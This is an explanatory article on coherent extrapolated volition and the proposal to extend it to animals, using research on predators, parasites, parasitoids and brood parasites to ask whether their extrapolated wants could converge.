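# Extrapolated Volition across Predators, Prey and Parasites

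## Extrapolated volition and the proposal to include animals

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal about what goal to give an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. The AI would act on the wants that people would share if they knew more, had thought longer and understood themselves better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and co-founder of the institute that published the idea, set it out in 2004. Philosophers class it as a form of indirect normativity, in which the designers specify a way of finding out what is good rather than specifying what is good directly.

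The original proposal covers only humans. Some authors would have the AI consult animals as well, in the same idealised way. But lions live by killing zebras, and zebras live by escaping lions and may have botfly larvae feeding in their stomachs. No state of the world gives all of these animals what they now want. Whether some state could give them what they *would* want after idealisation depends on how the idealisation works.

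### Fred and the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though his decision is for box A.

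We can describe Fred's mistake in several ways. He would be disappointed when he opened the box, he would later wish he had chosen the other one, he had wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have picked box B if he had known the facts. With one diamond and two boxes, all of these descriptions favor box B.

Extrapolation is the step from the actual Fred to an imagined Fred who knows where the diamond is. That step is small enough to go unnoticed, but Yudkowsky then describes a larger one. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what code a safe AI should contain. He would need years of study to answer, and the code he wrote would depend on how he spent those years. Yet his current wishes still bear on the question. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar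 system into paperclips. A creature can have a stake in a question it could never ask, which is why someone might consider extending the method to a zebra.

Yudkowsky calls the procedure that gets from the real Fred to his volition a "dynamic". The AI combines what it knows about Fred's mind with what it knows about the world to work out what Fred would want. But a procedure doesn't extrapolate Fred's volition just because someone says it does. Yudkowsky imagines one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving leaves, which Fred would object to. Some link to the original creature has to survive the improvements, or the resulting wants belong to somebody else.

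### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky describes the idealised people in four clauses. One is that they "knew more", as in the earlier diamond case. Another is that they "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. For example, someone might plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought they would find a simpler way, using three ropes and a teddy bear, and prefer it. In both cases the person's underlying want stays the same and only the plan changes.

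The next clause, "were more the people we wished we were", applies to the wants themselves. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, the extrapolated Fred is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. This result depends on a wish that Fred already has about his own wishes, so the clause would barely apply to an animal with no such wishes.

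Last, the idealised people "had grown up farther together". The AI has to estimate how people would affect one another over time, including whatever in social life makes them kinder, rather than what each would conclude alone. This is hard to predict for humans but easy enough to picture. It is much less clear what it would mean for a lion and a zebra to grow up farther together.

The definition also limits a person's volition to the desires that the person would want it to include. The AI acts only where the extrapolated volitions show coherence, which is roughly strong agreement not countered by strong disagreement.

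Yudkowsky also gives three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, calls them ad hoc, and expects to replace them with something better. Two of them come with bananas:

- *Spread* is unpredictability in what the extrapolated volition would be. There may be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that the AI cannot compute or that physics leaves open.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you would not want it, and if you did not get it you would complain indignantly that you wanted a banana.
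- *Distance* is the difficulty of explaining your volition to your present self. Fred accepts box B as soon as someone tells him about the diamond, so the distance is short. Sparing Steve lies at a medium distance, since Fred would need a good deal of growing up before he saw the point.

The present self cannot understand a volition at long distance. Yudkowsky's example is a remote future self who places a huge value on cheesecake for no reason that anyone now alive could follow. Distance can vary independently of the other measures, so a volition might be perfectly predictable and free of contradiction but still be very far from the creature it started with.

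### A first procedure and its base

The proposal is meant to prevent the people who build the AI from writing their own morals into it and leaving everyone afterwards stuck with their mistakes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal on a website that explained ideas in AI safety, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told such a machine to aim for glorious deaths in battle. Present-day people presumably have moral blind spots too. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that later generations might regard as crimes. The goal therefore has to allow for moral change without letting the programmers choose its direction.

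For this reason Yudkowsky meant CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what humanity wants, which its own answer could then replace. The extrapolated humans might prefer another way of extrapolating, a constitution, a legislature, or no such machine at all. If they wanted no machine, the system would shut itself down. Humanity may also want nothing coherent, and Yudkowsky insists that the AI must not force an answer in that case.

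Yudkowsky added the emphasis on a first step two days after finishing the essay, when he noticed that it had confused CEV as a starting procedure with CEV as a world to live in. He then assigned the detailed rules about coherence to the second, and would allow them in the starting procedure only if they did not make it too hard to reach better rules. Yudkowsky acknowledges in the text that these ideas were unsettled. The essay describes a goal but gives no method for building anything that pursues it.

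Someone still has to decide whose volitions to extrapolate at the start. Arbital calls this set the extrapolation base, and in CEV it consists of the humans alive at the time. It includes infants and members of uncontacted tribes but excludes dead people, other mammals and intelligent aliens, partly for fairness among the people who would have to live with the project and partly for fear of what stranger minds might want. Yudkowsky saw the human base as provisional. The extrapolated majority could choose to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. An online utilitarian critique titled *CEV* argues that the choice of minds is still arbitrary and that whoever makes it has already put their own values into the process.

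Recent writers on AI tend to be wary of CEV. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint to extrapolate to. *Position* (2026), which proposes holding AI to fixed minimum standards of honesty, accuracy, competence and lawfulness, objects that CEV depends on solving the whole extrapolation problem first. Both doubts arise even for humans alone, who share a psychology and can argue with one another, so including animals such as wasps in the extrapolation can hardly weaken either doubt.

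### Sentientist CEV

The philosopher Adrià Moret makes the fullest case for a wider base in *Taking into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023). Moret proposes Sentientist CEV, under which the AI would pursue what all sentient beings would all want if they had much longer to think, in better conditions. Sentient beings are those that can have good or bad experiences, including farmed and wild animals, and digital minds if anyone ever makes them.

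The procedure is Yudkowsky's with more participants. The AI builds a detailed model of each mind, whether a squirrel's or a person's, gives the model more knowledge and better reasoning, and identifies the resulting preferences. It changes the squirrel itself only if the extrapolated volitions call for it. Beings that do not exist yet join the base when they come into existence. Moret excludes them until then because an AI that counted them in advance could score well by filling the world with simple minds that are easy to please.

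The main argument for including animals is that leaving them out is risky. If CEV extrapolates only humans, animals' interests count only as much as the extrapolated humans would care about them. Moret compares this with a version of CEV that extrapolates only men. Perhaps men, after enough reflection, would treat women's interests as equal to their own, but nobody would take that risk if CEV could include women too. Moret thinks the odds are worse for animals, given how humans treat them now, and the stakes are larger, since a civilisation that spread life to other planets could also spread the suffering of wild animals.

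Moret presents these reasons as pro tanto, meaning that they favour the proposal but other reasons may outweigh them. A botched attempt might do more harm than a successful attempt at something less ambitious, and people who prefer ordinary CEV might fight back in ways that leave animals worse off.

The comparison with men shows that leaving a group out is dangerous, but it shows less about whether including the group would work. Adding women to a base of men brings in mostly familiar kinds of wants, and neither group has to eat the other. Moret says that nobody currently has any idea what the squirrels' extrapolated preferences would look like, and lions pose the further problem that they eat zebras. Moret considers predators as an objection and replies that their victims' volitions would weigh heavily against anything terrible. That may well be right about the worst outcomes, but it leaves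 open what the AI should do for the lion.

### Lions, zebras, botflies and wasps

Animals live off other animals in different ways, which harm their victims to different degrees. A predator kills other animals, its prey, for food, as lions kill zebras. A parasite lives on or in another organism, its host, and harms it. Botfly larvae, for example, grow inside living mammals. Biologists also count as parasites animals that live off a host's care, such as cuckoo chicks in other birds' nests. A parasitoid is an insect whose young develop in or on a host and normally kill it. Many ichneumonid wasps lay their eggs in caterpillars, and the larvae eat their way out.

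*Parasites in food webs* (Lafferty, Allesina and colleagues, 2008), a review of who eats whom in nature, distinguishes predators, parasites and parasitoids by their number of victims. A predator kills many animals over its life. A typical parasite feeds on one host during each stage of its life and usually does not kill it. A parasitoid kills one host. So a lion kills many zebras to survive and a parasitoid wasp kills one caterpillar, while a botfly may only harm a zebra's health. Some animals, such as mosquitoes and leeches, fit none of these descriptions because they feed on many victims, as a predator does, but take only a little from each.

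An animal can also both eat others and be eaten. Lafferty and colleagues count at least 54 kinds of consumer that eat lions. A few are large carnivores, including other lions, and the rest are infectious agents, including 31 kinds of parasitic worm. Parasitism is the most common way of living off other organisms, so a solution for lions and zebras would leave most of the problem unsolved. Arbital uses the parasitic ichneumonid wasp as its example of a volition too alien to include.

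Moret would include any creature with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Assuming that all these animals want things, even the wasp and the worm, could their wants converge if each animal knew more and had thought longer? Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to reduce human disagreement partly because much of it rests on factual mistakes, but the conflict between lion and zebra does not. If the animals' wants do not converge, would the AI stand back, look for a compromise, or take a side? Philosophers have long argued over whether humans should protect wild animals from predators and parasites, mostly without considering superintelligence. Their arguments might give an AI grounds for preferring one animal's wants to another's, or for changing the animals so that their wants no longer conflict.

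## Where the interests of predators, prey and parasites clash and where they do not

An AI that extrapolated a lion's volition would start from what the lion wants now. Animals cannot report their wants, so the best available guide is what makes their lives better or worse, which biologists can partly measure. For both lions and zebras, a better life includes food, health, safety and surviving offspring.

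Two parties have strictly opposed interests when every gain for one is a loss for the other, as when two people split a fixed sum of money. Such parties have nothing to agree on unless their wants change. Interests are mixed when the parties disagree about some outcomes but agree that others would be worse for both. A buyer and a seller want different prices, but both may lose if the deal falls through. Most relations between animals are mixed, though the shared interest is often small.

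### Carnivores and their prey

When a lion kills a zebra, the lion gains a few days' food and the zebra loses the rest of its life. A lion that misses can usually try again, but it cannot give up hunting altogether because it is an obligate carnivore, an animal that cannot live in nature without eating other animals. The two animals' interests in the kill are strictly opposed, and nothing in present nature gives both what they need.

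A hunt can also end badly for both predator and prey. *Resolving a conservation dilemma* (O'Brien, Kinnaird and colleagues, 2018), a study of lions and zebras in Kenya, cites field research in which predators succeeded in 10% to 28% of their attempts. In the failed attempts, both animals spent energy and risked injury, and both would have been better off without the hunt. Prey can also kill their predators. *Temporal Variation in Wolf Predation Dynamics in Yellowstone* (Metz, Smith and colleagues) reports that wolves in this American national park are most likely to die of injuries from hoofed animals in summer, when adult elk are in better condition.

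Wolves and bison come closer to an outcome that suits both, because wolves also eat bison that have died of other causes. Bison made up under 2% of the animals that wolves killed in winter, but they supplied a fifth of the wolves' winter food between 2005 and 2014. A bison that has died giving birth loses nothing more when wolves eat her. Still, the wolves mostly eat animals they have killed themselves. *Diets, dominance hierarchies, and kleptoparasitism drive asymmetrical interactions between wolves and cougars* (2026) records 852 occasions on which wolves fed on hoofed animals, and the wolves had made the kill in 716 of them.

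O'Brien and colleagues put GPS collars on 21 lionesses and searched the places where the animals had stopped for two hours or more. They estimated that each lion kills about 28 plains zebras a year and one Grevy's zebra, a much rarer species. The estimate may be too high because they credited every carcass to the collared lions, and lions and hyenas regularly take each other's kills. Even so, at anything near this rate, one lion would kill a few hundred zebras in ten years. The news site WyoFile reports an estimate by Doug Smith, of Yellowstone's wolf project, that each wolf kills about 16 elk a year, mostly with the help of its pack.

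The usual figure for the share of deaths that predators cause is 55%. It comes from *Cause‐specific mortality of the world's terrestrial vertebrates* (Hill, DeVault and Belant, 2019), which combined 1,114 studies in which researchers tagged wild mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians with transmitters and tried to find every one that died. The studies followed 120,657 animals of 305 species and established the cause of 42,755 deaths. Predators caused 55% of those deaths, and legal hunting caused 17%. *Nature without Suffering* (Bruers, Davis and colleagues, 2024), which argues for turning predators into plant-eaters, cites the 55% as the share of terrestrial vertebrates that predation kills, a broader claim than the study's data cover.

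The 55% is a share of recorded deaths in an unusual sample. North American studies make up 85% of it, hunted species are over-represented, and bats and primates are absent. Predators accounted for a larger share of deaths among small mammals and young ones, and transmitters suit large animals better, so the true share for mammals may well be higher. Leaving out the 28% of deaths that humans caused directly would also raise the figure, to about three-quarters. But the figure may overstate the effect of predation, because when wolves kill a starving elk, researchers may record a predation death even though hunger would have killed the elk within weeks. The figure also does not cover fish or insects, which make up most of the animal kingdom.

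### Parasites and parasitoids

A typical parasite gains food and shelter, and its host loses some food or health. Their interests overlap more than those of a lion and a zebra. A botfly larva in a zebra's stomach will die if the zebra dies too soon, so both do better if the zebra finds grass and outruns the lion. Their interests conflict over the larva's presence, since the zebra would be better off without it, but both can live and breed if the infestation is light and the zebra is well fed.

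Only some parasites share their host's interest in escaping predators. Dobson, Lafferty and colleagues (2008) point out in *Homage to Linnaeus*, a survey of how many parasites there are, that a parasite often dies when a predator eats its host. But some parasites continue their life cycle inside the predator, and many of these have evolved to change the prey's behaviour so that it is easier to catch. Such a parasite needs its host to stay alive for a while and then be eaten by the right kind of predator.

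Poulin and Randhawa (2013) sort parasites into six general strategies in *Evolution of parasitism along convergent lines*. One is parasitic castration, in which the parasite keeps the host alive but stops it from breeding. The host may go on feeding and growing for a long time, and how much it has lost depends on whether we consider its own life or its descendants.

In parasitoidism, another of the six strategies, a wasp larva gets enough food to grow up and the caterpillar loses its life. In many species the caterpillar goes on eating with the larva inside it, and during that time both do better if no bird finds them. After that, their interests are strictly opposed. A lion that fails to catch one zebra can look for another, or for a carcass, but the larva has only the caterpillar it hatched in. In nature today, there is practically no way for both of them to become adults.

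Estimates of how many species are parasites vary widely, mostly because biologists count different things. Dobson and colleagues put the share at about 40% of known species and found a similar share in salt marshes in California and Mexico. *Data from: Independent origins of parasitism in Animalia* (2016), which summarises a survey of the whole animal kingdom, suggests that nearly half of all animals may be parasites and that parasitism has evolved separately at least 223 times. Costello (2016), in *Parasite Rates of Discovery, Global Species Richness and Host Specificity*, puts the share at only about 5% of named species.

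Costello's figure covers only parasites of animals, so it leaves out insects that feed on plants. It also excludes over 100,000 species of parasitoid, which Costello classes as predators because they kill their hosts. Including them would roughly double the 5%. Costello also argues that local counts, such as the one in the salt marshes, overstate the worldwide share of parasites because the same parasites turn up in many places.

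The total number of species is uncertain too. In *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species*, Colwell, Guzman and colleagues (2026) used DNA from 1.6 million insects caught in Costa Rica to estimate that there are at least 14 to 20 million insect species. Most experts had accepted about six million. Parasitoid wasps alone may account for 0.8 to 1.1 million species, by one estimate in *Species richness estimation of the Afrotropical Darwin wasps*. None of these figures gives the number of individual animals, which matters more if the extrapolation base includes each animal separately.

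### Cuckoos and their hosts

Biologists call cuckoos brood parasites because other birds raise their young. The common cuckoo often lays its eggs in the nests of reed warblers and gains a grown chick without having to feed it. The warbler parents and their chicks do not lose equally. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' eggs and chicks out of the nest, so its conflict with the warbler chicks is about as strict as the one between a wasp larva and its caterpillar host.

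The adult warblers lose a brood and some weeks of work, but they survive and may nest again. While they feed the cuckoo chick, they and the chick both benefit from plentiful insects and the absence of hawks. Some other brood parasites do less damage. Cowbird chicks, for example, often grow up beside the host's own chicks. The hosts would still do better with an undisturbed nest, but sometimes every chick in a shared nest survives.

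It is also unclear how much of this the adult warbler minds. It behaves much the same when feeding a cuckoo as when feeding its own chick. If it only wants to feed whatever is begging in its nest, it is getting what it wants, even though it is failing to pass on its genes. If it wants living young of its own, the cuckoo has deprived it of something important. We cannot tell which it wants from its behaviour before it learns the truth.

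### Genes, herds and individual animals

Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies, whether or not the animals carrying them have good lives. In a herd of steady size, a cow elk that bears ten calves will on average leave two that grow up to breed. The other eight die first or never breed, yet the genes for bearing so many calves can spread. Male lions that take over a pride often kill its cubs, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner. The killing helps spread the males' genes, but it harms the cubs and leaves the pride with fewer young.

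The same gap is wider in parasites. Dobson and colleagues note that when parasites have to move up or down the food chain, only a minority succeed in infecting a host, and other animals eat most of the rest. A species of worm can therefore flourish while the great majority of its young die early.

Extrapolated volition belongs to individuals. A gene or a herd has no wants to extrapolate, so a benefit to either counts only as far as some animal would care about it. This matters for a common defence of predation, that prey need predators to remove weak animals and prevent overcrowding.

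Some evidence supports the defence. In Yellowstone, wolves tend to kill elk that are very young, old or in poor condition. O'Brien and colleagues note that herds without predators can become so dense that they damage the plants they feed on, although the effect of losing predators altogether is a larger ecological question. The survivors in a smaller herd may well have more to eat.

But several herds have shrunk after predators returned. Metz and colleagues report that the northern part of Yellowstone had at least 15,000 elk in the winter of 1995–96, soon after wolves came back, and at least 5,000 two decades later. *Ecosystem Scale Declines in Elk Recruitment and Population Growth with Wolf Colonization* (2014) attributes to wolves about 52% of the fall in the number of young elk per female in the six herds it covers. Managers introduced lions to Lewa, a fenced reserve in Kenya, in 2000,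 and within three years counts of plains zebras had fallen by 17% and of Grevy's zebras by 19%.

Wolves and lions may not have been the main cause of these declines. In Yellowstone, bears killed about four times as many elk calves as wolves did, and human hunting and weather also affected the herd. At Lewa, fencing and competition for grass may have contributed to the longer decline in zebras. Still, these cases give little support to the idea that a herd needs predators to keep up its numbers, though it may need them to keep the remaining animals in good condition.

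An elk killed by wolves gets none of the extra grass, and how much it loses depends on the life it would otherwise have had. An old elk with no fat left in its bone marrow may have been close to starving, and a quick death might have spared it some suffering. A healthy calf loses nearly its whole life, and newborn calves make up 64% of the elk that Yellowstone's wolves kill in summer. The benefit to the herd gives the calf no reason to want wolves around. Some elk gain from the deaths of others, so there is a conflict of interest within the herd as well as between elk and wolves.

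### Animals on several sides

Like lions, many predators are also prey. The fisher, a North American relative of the marten, hunts smaller animals. *Patterns of Natural and Human-Caused Mortality Factors of a Rare Forest Carnivore* reports the causes of death of 129 collared fishers in California. Other predators killed 90 of them. In the Yellowstone study of wolves and cougars, researchers recorded the deaths of twelve adult cougars. Wolves killed two of them, and each time took over the elk that the cougar had caught. Wolves also kill one another. The National Park Service's *Yellowstone Wolf, Cougar, and Elk Project Annual Report* (2024) lists 211 animals that wolves killed or may have killed that year, including two wolves.

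Nearly all of these animals also host parasites. *How Can We Understand the Genomic Basis of Nematode Parasitism?* states that nematodes, or roundworms, live on every species of animal and plant. When Dobson and colleagues added parasites to a salt marsh food web, the number of feeding links rose fourfold.

A lioness with cubs and gut worms has interests as a predator, as a parent of prey and as a host. She benefits when her hunt succeeds and when a hyena fails to catch her cubs, and she would be better off if the worms starved. A rule that always favoured the eater would feed her but let hyenas take her cubs, while a rule that always favoured the victim would protect her cubs and rid her of worms but leave her with nothing to eat.

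## What a predator or a parasite would want if it knew more

The lioness with cubs and gut worms has probably never noticed the worms. Some kinds reach her as cysts in the meat she eats, and if she knew this, she might leave an infected carcass alone. She would still want to be fed and healthy, and would change only her plan. The clause "knew more" has the same effect on Fred, who still wants the diamond but changes his choice of box when he learns which one holds it.

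Knowledge would also help the zebra, at the expense of the animals that live off it. Some botflies glue their eggs to an animal's hair, and the larvae reach its stomach after it licks itself. A zebra that understood this would stop licking itself, and the botfly would lose its host. If the zebra also knew where the lions were lying, it would graze somewhere else, and the lions would lose a meal. Better information would make these animals more skilful opponents, but it wouldn't bring their wants any closer together.

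A botfly larva could do very little with extra knowledge. It hooks itself to a zebra's stomach lining, feeds for months and leaves with the dung. If it wants anything at all, it presumably wants to stay attached and keep feeding. It might want fewer other larvae there if it knew that a heavy infestation can make the zebra ill.

A lion that learned exactly how a zebra feels with teeth in its throat might still want to kill it. People who learn what happens in slaughterhouses sometimes stop eating meat, but most of them already cared about animals to some degree. The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued in 1981 that anyone who fully grasps another's suffering will come to want not to suffer like that in the other's place. Even if he is right, the lion could want not to be bitten if it were a zebra and still want to bite zebras. To get from there to moral concern, Hare also relied on the rule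 that moral judgements apply equally to everyone, and lions make no moral judgements.

A lion that "thought faster" would find better ways of getting meat. It might plan better ambushes, or work out that zebras are easier to catch in a pen than on a plain. Humans, who also eat meat, thought longer about how to get it and invented farming. A clever enough lion might also find a way to get meat without any zebras, which would satisfy it if it kills only for food, but not if it wants to kill for the sake of killing.

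### Cats that leave a meal to kill

One way to find out what a predator wants is to give it food when it is hungry and see whether it still kills. Adamec (1976), in *The interaction of hunger and preying in the domestic cat*, tested six cats that had not eaten for 48 hours. Adamec first offered them foods in pairs to see which they ate more of. The foods were three commercial cat foods, salmon, and freshly killed rats, either warm or cooled. On later days, each hungry cat had one of these foods for 45 seconds before Adamec brought in a live rat. Except when they were eating the food they liked most, the cats stopped eating, crossed four feet, leapt off a shelf and killed the rat, then carried it back to the dish and continued their meal.

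The cats usually preferred the food in the dish to rat, so they were not leaving it for something tastier. They attacked in the same way, and as quickly, as when there was no food in front of them. Adamec concluded that hunger strengthens a tendency to kill, which then takes priority over eating.

This may be killing for its own sake, but a cat that cared only about food would also do well to kill the rat before eating, because the rat might escape and the food in the dish would still be there afterwards. Adamec suggests that the tendency may have evolved for much this reason, since wild cats often fail to catch anything and benefit from taking every chance. That would explain why cats have the tendency, but not what a cat wants when it jumps off the shelf. These cats were also very hungry, and a cat with a full stomach might have stayed where it was.

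In *Provision of High Meat Content Food and Object Play Reduce Predation* (2021), Cecchetti, Crowley and colleagues studied 355 cats in 219 households in south-west England. All the cats already had regular meals and a record of bringing prey home. Owners counted the prey for seven weeks, took a week to introduce a change, and counted for another five weeks. Some owners switched their cats to a grain-free food with meat as its main protein source. Others played with their cat for five to ten minutes a day, using a fishing-rod toy for it to stalk and a toy mouse for it to bite and kick. A control group changed nothing.

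Relative to the control group and the first seven weeks, cats on the meat-rich food brought home 36% fewer animals, and cats whose owners played with them brought home 25% fewer. Cats that had to get their usual dry food out of a puzzle feeder, a ball that releases a little at a time, brought home 33% more. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that these cats may have been hungry or frustrated.

The food result suggests that the cats did some of their hunting to get nutrients. Cats need nutrients, such as the amino acid taurine, that plants supply poorly, and a cat that gets too little of them from its bowl may look for more outside. The play result suggests that a cat may also want to stalk and catch something, whether or not it gets a meal. A toy mouse can partly satisfy that want without any animal dying. But neither change came close to ending the hunting. The 66 cats on the meat-rich food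 still brought home 271 animals in five weeks.

The owners knew what change they were making, which may have affected their counts, and they could count only what the cats brought home. Small collar-camera studies suggest that cats bring home about a fifth of what they catch. Cecchetti and colleagues could not rule out that the cats killed as much as before and left more of it outside, although they thought this unlikely. The evidence on play is also mixed. *What the Cat Dragged in*, a later British study of cats' prey, cites other research in which play increased predation, and suggests that play may relieve the desire to hunt in some cats and sharpen the hunting skills of others.

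Regular meals seem to make a larger difference to cats that previously had to find their own food. *Evaluating the Effects of Managed Free-Roaming Cat Populations on Prey* used chemical traces in fur to compare the diets of 122 cats at a rural property in Canada before and after people began to feed them. Their diet shifted from wild prey to commercial food, until it resembled that of indoor cats. A nearby mink farm, another source of raw meat, closed during the same period, which makes the effect of the feeding harder to isolate. The fur traces also show only what a cat ate, so a cat that killed mice and left them on the ground would look the same as one that had stopped hunting. The animal charity Four Paws says well-fed cats often kill prey without eating it, because they find hunting exciting and rewarding in itself.

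### Killing more than they can eat

Wild carnivores sometimes kill far more than they eat, which biologists call surplus killing. A fox in a henhouse is a familiar example. The zoologist Hans Kruuk described a dark, stormy night in the Serengeti in the 1960s when spotted hyenas killed 82 Thomson's gazelles and ate little of the meat. The gazelles had apparently made little effort to escape.

The hyenas killed more gazelles than they needed to fill their stomachs. Kruuk argued that a full stomach stops a carnivore from searching for prey but not from killing prey right in front of it. Catching an animal normally takes a long search, so a full carnivore rarely gets the chance to kill another. Some predators also store surplus meat or come back for it, so a kill that looks wasteful may provide food for later.

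Surplus killing shows that hunger does not fully control killing, but not that hyenas want gazelles dead. They may want the chase, or the sight of a gazelle standing still may trigger an attack without any want, as dust triggers a sneeze. Experiments with well-fed cats could help separate these explanations. If a cat worked hard for the chance to hunt, for example by pressing a lever many times, we would have more reason to think that it wanted to hunt. It would be evidence against the cat wanting a rat to die if a toy satisfied it as fully as the rat did.

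It is just as hard to draw conclusions from an animal that does not kill. Adamec's *Behavioral and Epileptic Determinants of Predatory Attack Behavior in the Cat* reports that the cats that did not kill rats were also more defensive towards their surroundings in general. Adamec treats this defensiveness as suppressing the attack, so a timid cat may want the rat as much as a bold one does.

Lions may be easier to satisfy than cats. A zebra can break a lion's jaw with a kick, so hunting is much more dangerous for a lion than catching mice is for a cat, and lions readily eat animals that hyenas have killed. This suggests that lions kill mostly to get food. Parasites are a simpler case still, because a botfly larva gains nothing from the zebra's discomfort, and a wasp larva eats its caterpillar because it has no other food. If these larvae have wants, the harm to the host is probably a side effect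 of satisfying them.

Yudkowsky and Moret both imagine a superintelligence working from a detailed model of each mind, so it would not have to rely on behaviour. It might be able to find out whether a lion with plenty of meat would still feel that something was missing. But a lion's mind may not divide its wants into means and ends. People make that division partly by giving reasons for what they do, and lions don't give reasons. If a lion's mind makes no such division, a more detailed model will not reveal whether the lion values hunting itself or only the meat.

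### Animals with no wishes about their wishes

If a lion does want to kill for the sake of killing, knowing more and thinking better will probably not change that. The clause "were more the people we wished we were" removed Fred's wish to kill Steve only because Fred already hoped to hate nobody, and as far as anyone knows, no lion hopes to become one that does not hunt.

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a creature a "wanton" if it has desires but does not care which of them move it to act. He counted all nonhuman animals and very young children as wantons. A hungry lion that is also afraid of a zebra's hooves has conflicting desires and may hold back. This shows only that its fear is stronger than its hunger at that moment, not that it would prefer to be less afraid or less hungry for zebras.

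Yudkowsky's 2004 essay raises the same difficulty about infants rather than lions. He writes that an AI extrapolating purely from an infant's own wishes might find too little moral and social complexity for the infant to want what adults would call rescue. The AI might make the infant a kind of super-infant, with more power and the same concerns, instead of letting it become an ordinary human. A six-month-old does not have the idea that it should grow into an adult human, which comes from its genes and its parents.

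Yudkowsky uses this as a reason to extrapolate humanity together, so that other people's wishes for infants can count. He does not think the answer is obvious, and he imagines a later civilisation that sees nothing wrong with super-infants. But an infant at least has a normal adult form that most people would want for it. A lion cub's normal adult form is a lion that kills zebras, so the wish for it to become something gentler has to come from somebody other than the lion.

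The last clause, "had grown up farther together", may be more useful to the AI. In 1930 the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo reported that about 85% of kittens raised with a rat-killing mother killed rats themselves, compared with 45% of those raised alone and 17% of those raised with a rat companion. A cat's willingness to kill therefore depends a good deal on its early life, and perhaps a lion's does too.

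The AI would still have to choose which early life to imagine. Lions and zebras affect one another mainly by chasing and running away, and more years of that would not make a lion gentler. To get the peaceful cat, the AI has to imagine it as a kitten living with rats, but the cat's wants give no reason to choose that childhood over one with its mother. In Yudkowsky's terms, the cat's volition has a large spread, because extrapolating it could produce either a peaceful cat or one that hunts.

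### The rat that does not avoid cats

Some parasites change what their hosts do, which makes it harder to say where extrapolation should start. *Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in cats. It also infects rats and mice, and returns to a cat when the cat eats one. Healthy rats avoid the smell of cat urine, even laboratory rats that have never met a cat. In 2000 Manuel Berdoy and colleagues at Oxford reported that infected rats lost this aversion, and that some preferred places that smelled of cat. Later experiments on mice suggest that the infection may reduce fear in general, not just fear of cats.

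An AI extrapolating an infected rat's volition might not need to decide whether the missing fear belonged to the rat. The rat presumably still wants to stay alive. If it knew that the smell came from a cat and that cats kill rats, it would have a reason to keep away whether or not it felt afraid. This knowledge would replace the warning that the parasite took away, as long as the rat's interest in the smell is weaker than its desire to live.

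Extrapolating what an animal would want if it knew more does not work if a parasite has changed what the animal ultimately wants. Some wasps lay their eggs in caterpillars that survive for a time after the larvae emerge. The caterpillar stops feeding, stays beside the wasps' cocoons and swings its head violently at insects that come near, and then it dies. If that caterpillar wants anything, it may want to guard the cocoons, in which case more knowledge would only make it better at guarding them.

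An article on the web forum LessWrong about extrapolated volition as a theory of right and wrong uses the example of a pill that makes you want to kill people. On this theory the pill would not make killing right, because your standard comes from the mind you have before taking it. After taking it, you would want something other than what is right. By analogy, if a rat is healthy when the AI starts work and is infected later, we might still judge it by what it wanted when it was healthy. The analogy doesn't cover a rat that is already infected when the AI starts work, because the theory ties each individual's standard to their mind at a particular moment, and that rat's mind is infected.

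The AI could instead remove the parasite from its model and see what the rat wants then, but this may not be enough to restore the rat's fear of cats. Wendy Ingram and colleagues at Berkeley found in 2013 that mice infected with a weakened strain still did not avoid the smell of cats months later, when the researchers could no longer find the parasite in their brains. The AI would have to model the mouse as it was before infection to recover that fear, and it would need a reason to prefer that version to the present one.

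One possible reason is that the mouse's fear of cats came from its own genes, while the loss of that fear came from a parasite. But a mouse does not choose its genes either, and genes can also produce wants that serve an animal badly, such as the urge that drives males of some species to exhaust themselves in a single breeding season. A more useful test may be whether a want fits with the animal's other wants. Walking up to cats fits badly with wanting food, company and a long life. A lion's desire to hunt passes the test easily because it fits with nearly everything else about the lion.

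### How far to extrapolate a lion

The AI could make only small changes to the lion. It would add facts about where meat is and what it contains, and improve the lion's planning a little. The result would clearly still be this lion's volition. It would still include eating zebras unless other meat was available, so nearly all of the conflict would remain.

The AI could also go much further and add language, moral concepts and thousands of years of thinking to its model of the lion. The resulting mind might well decide that zebras matter, but it would have little in common with the lion, and the AI would have introduced much of the difference. Replacing a lion with a philosopher would have the same fault as replacing Fred with a potted plant, even if the philosopher gave much better answers.

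Yudkowsky's measure of distance is little help in finding a point between these two, because it depends on explaining the volition to the present self, and nobody can explain anything to a lion. An AI could instead give the lion the outcome and see whether it settled down, as Fred is satisfied when he opens box B. This would identify some short steps, such as from dangerous meat to safe meat. But an animal can also settle down in circumstances it would never have chosen, so its doing so is weak evidence that it would have wanted the outcome.

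Moret replies that humans are in much the same position. Nobody now has the abilities needed to work out their own extrapolated volition, and the procedure supplies those abilities to people and squirrels alike. The squirrel needs more help, but Moret sees this as only a difference of degree. The squirrel also has desires to start from, because any sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones.

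The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objects that CEV would in effect replace present humans with enhanced successors. Moret replies that the AI enhances only its models of these minds, and that even if the extrapolated volitions favoured enhancing the animals themselves, they could survive it. The changes would have to be gradual, add abilities without removing old ones, and leave the animal with its memories and many of its basic desires.

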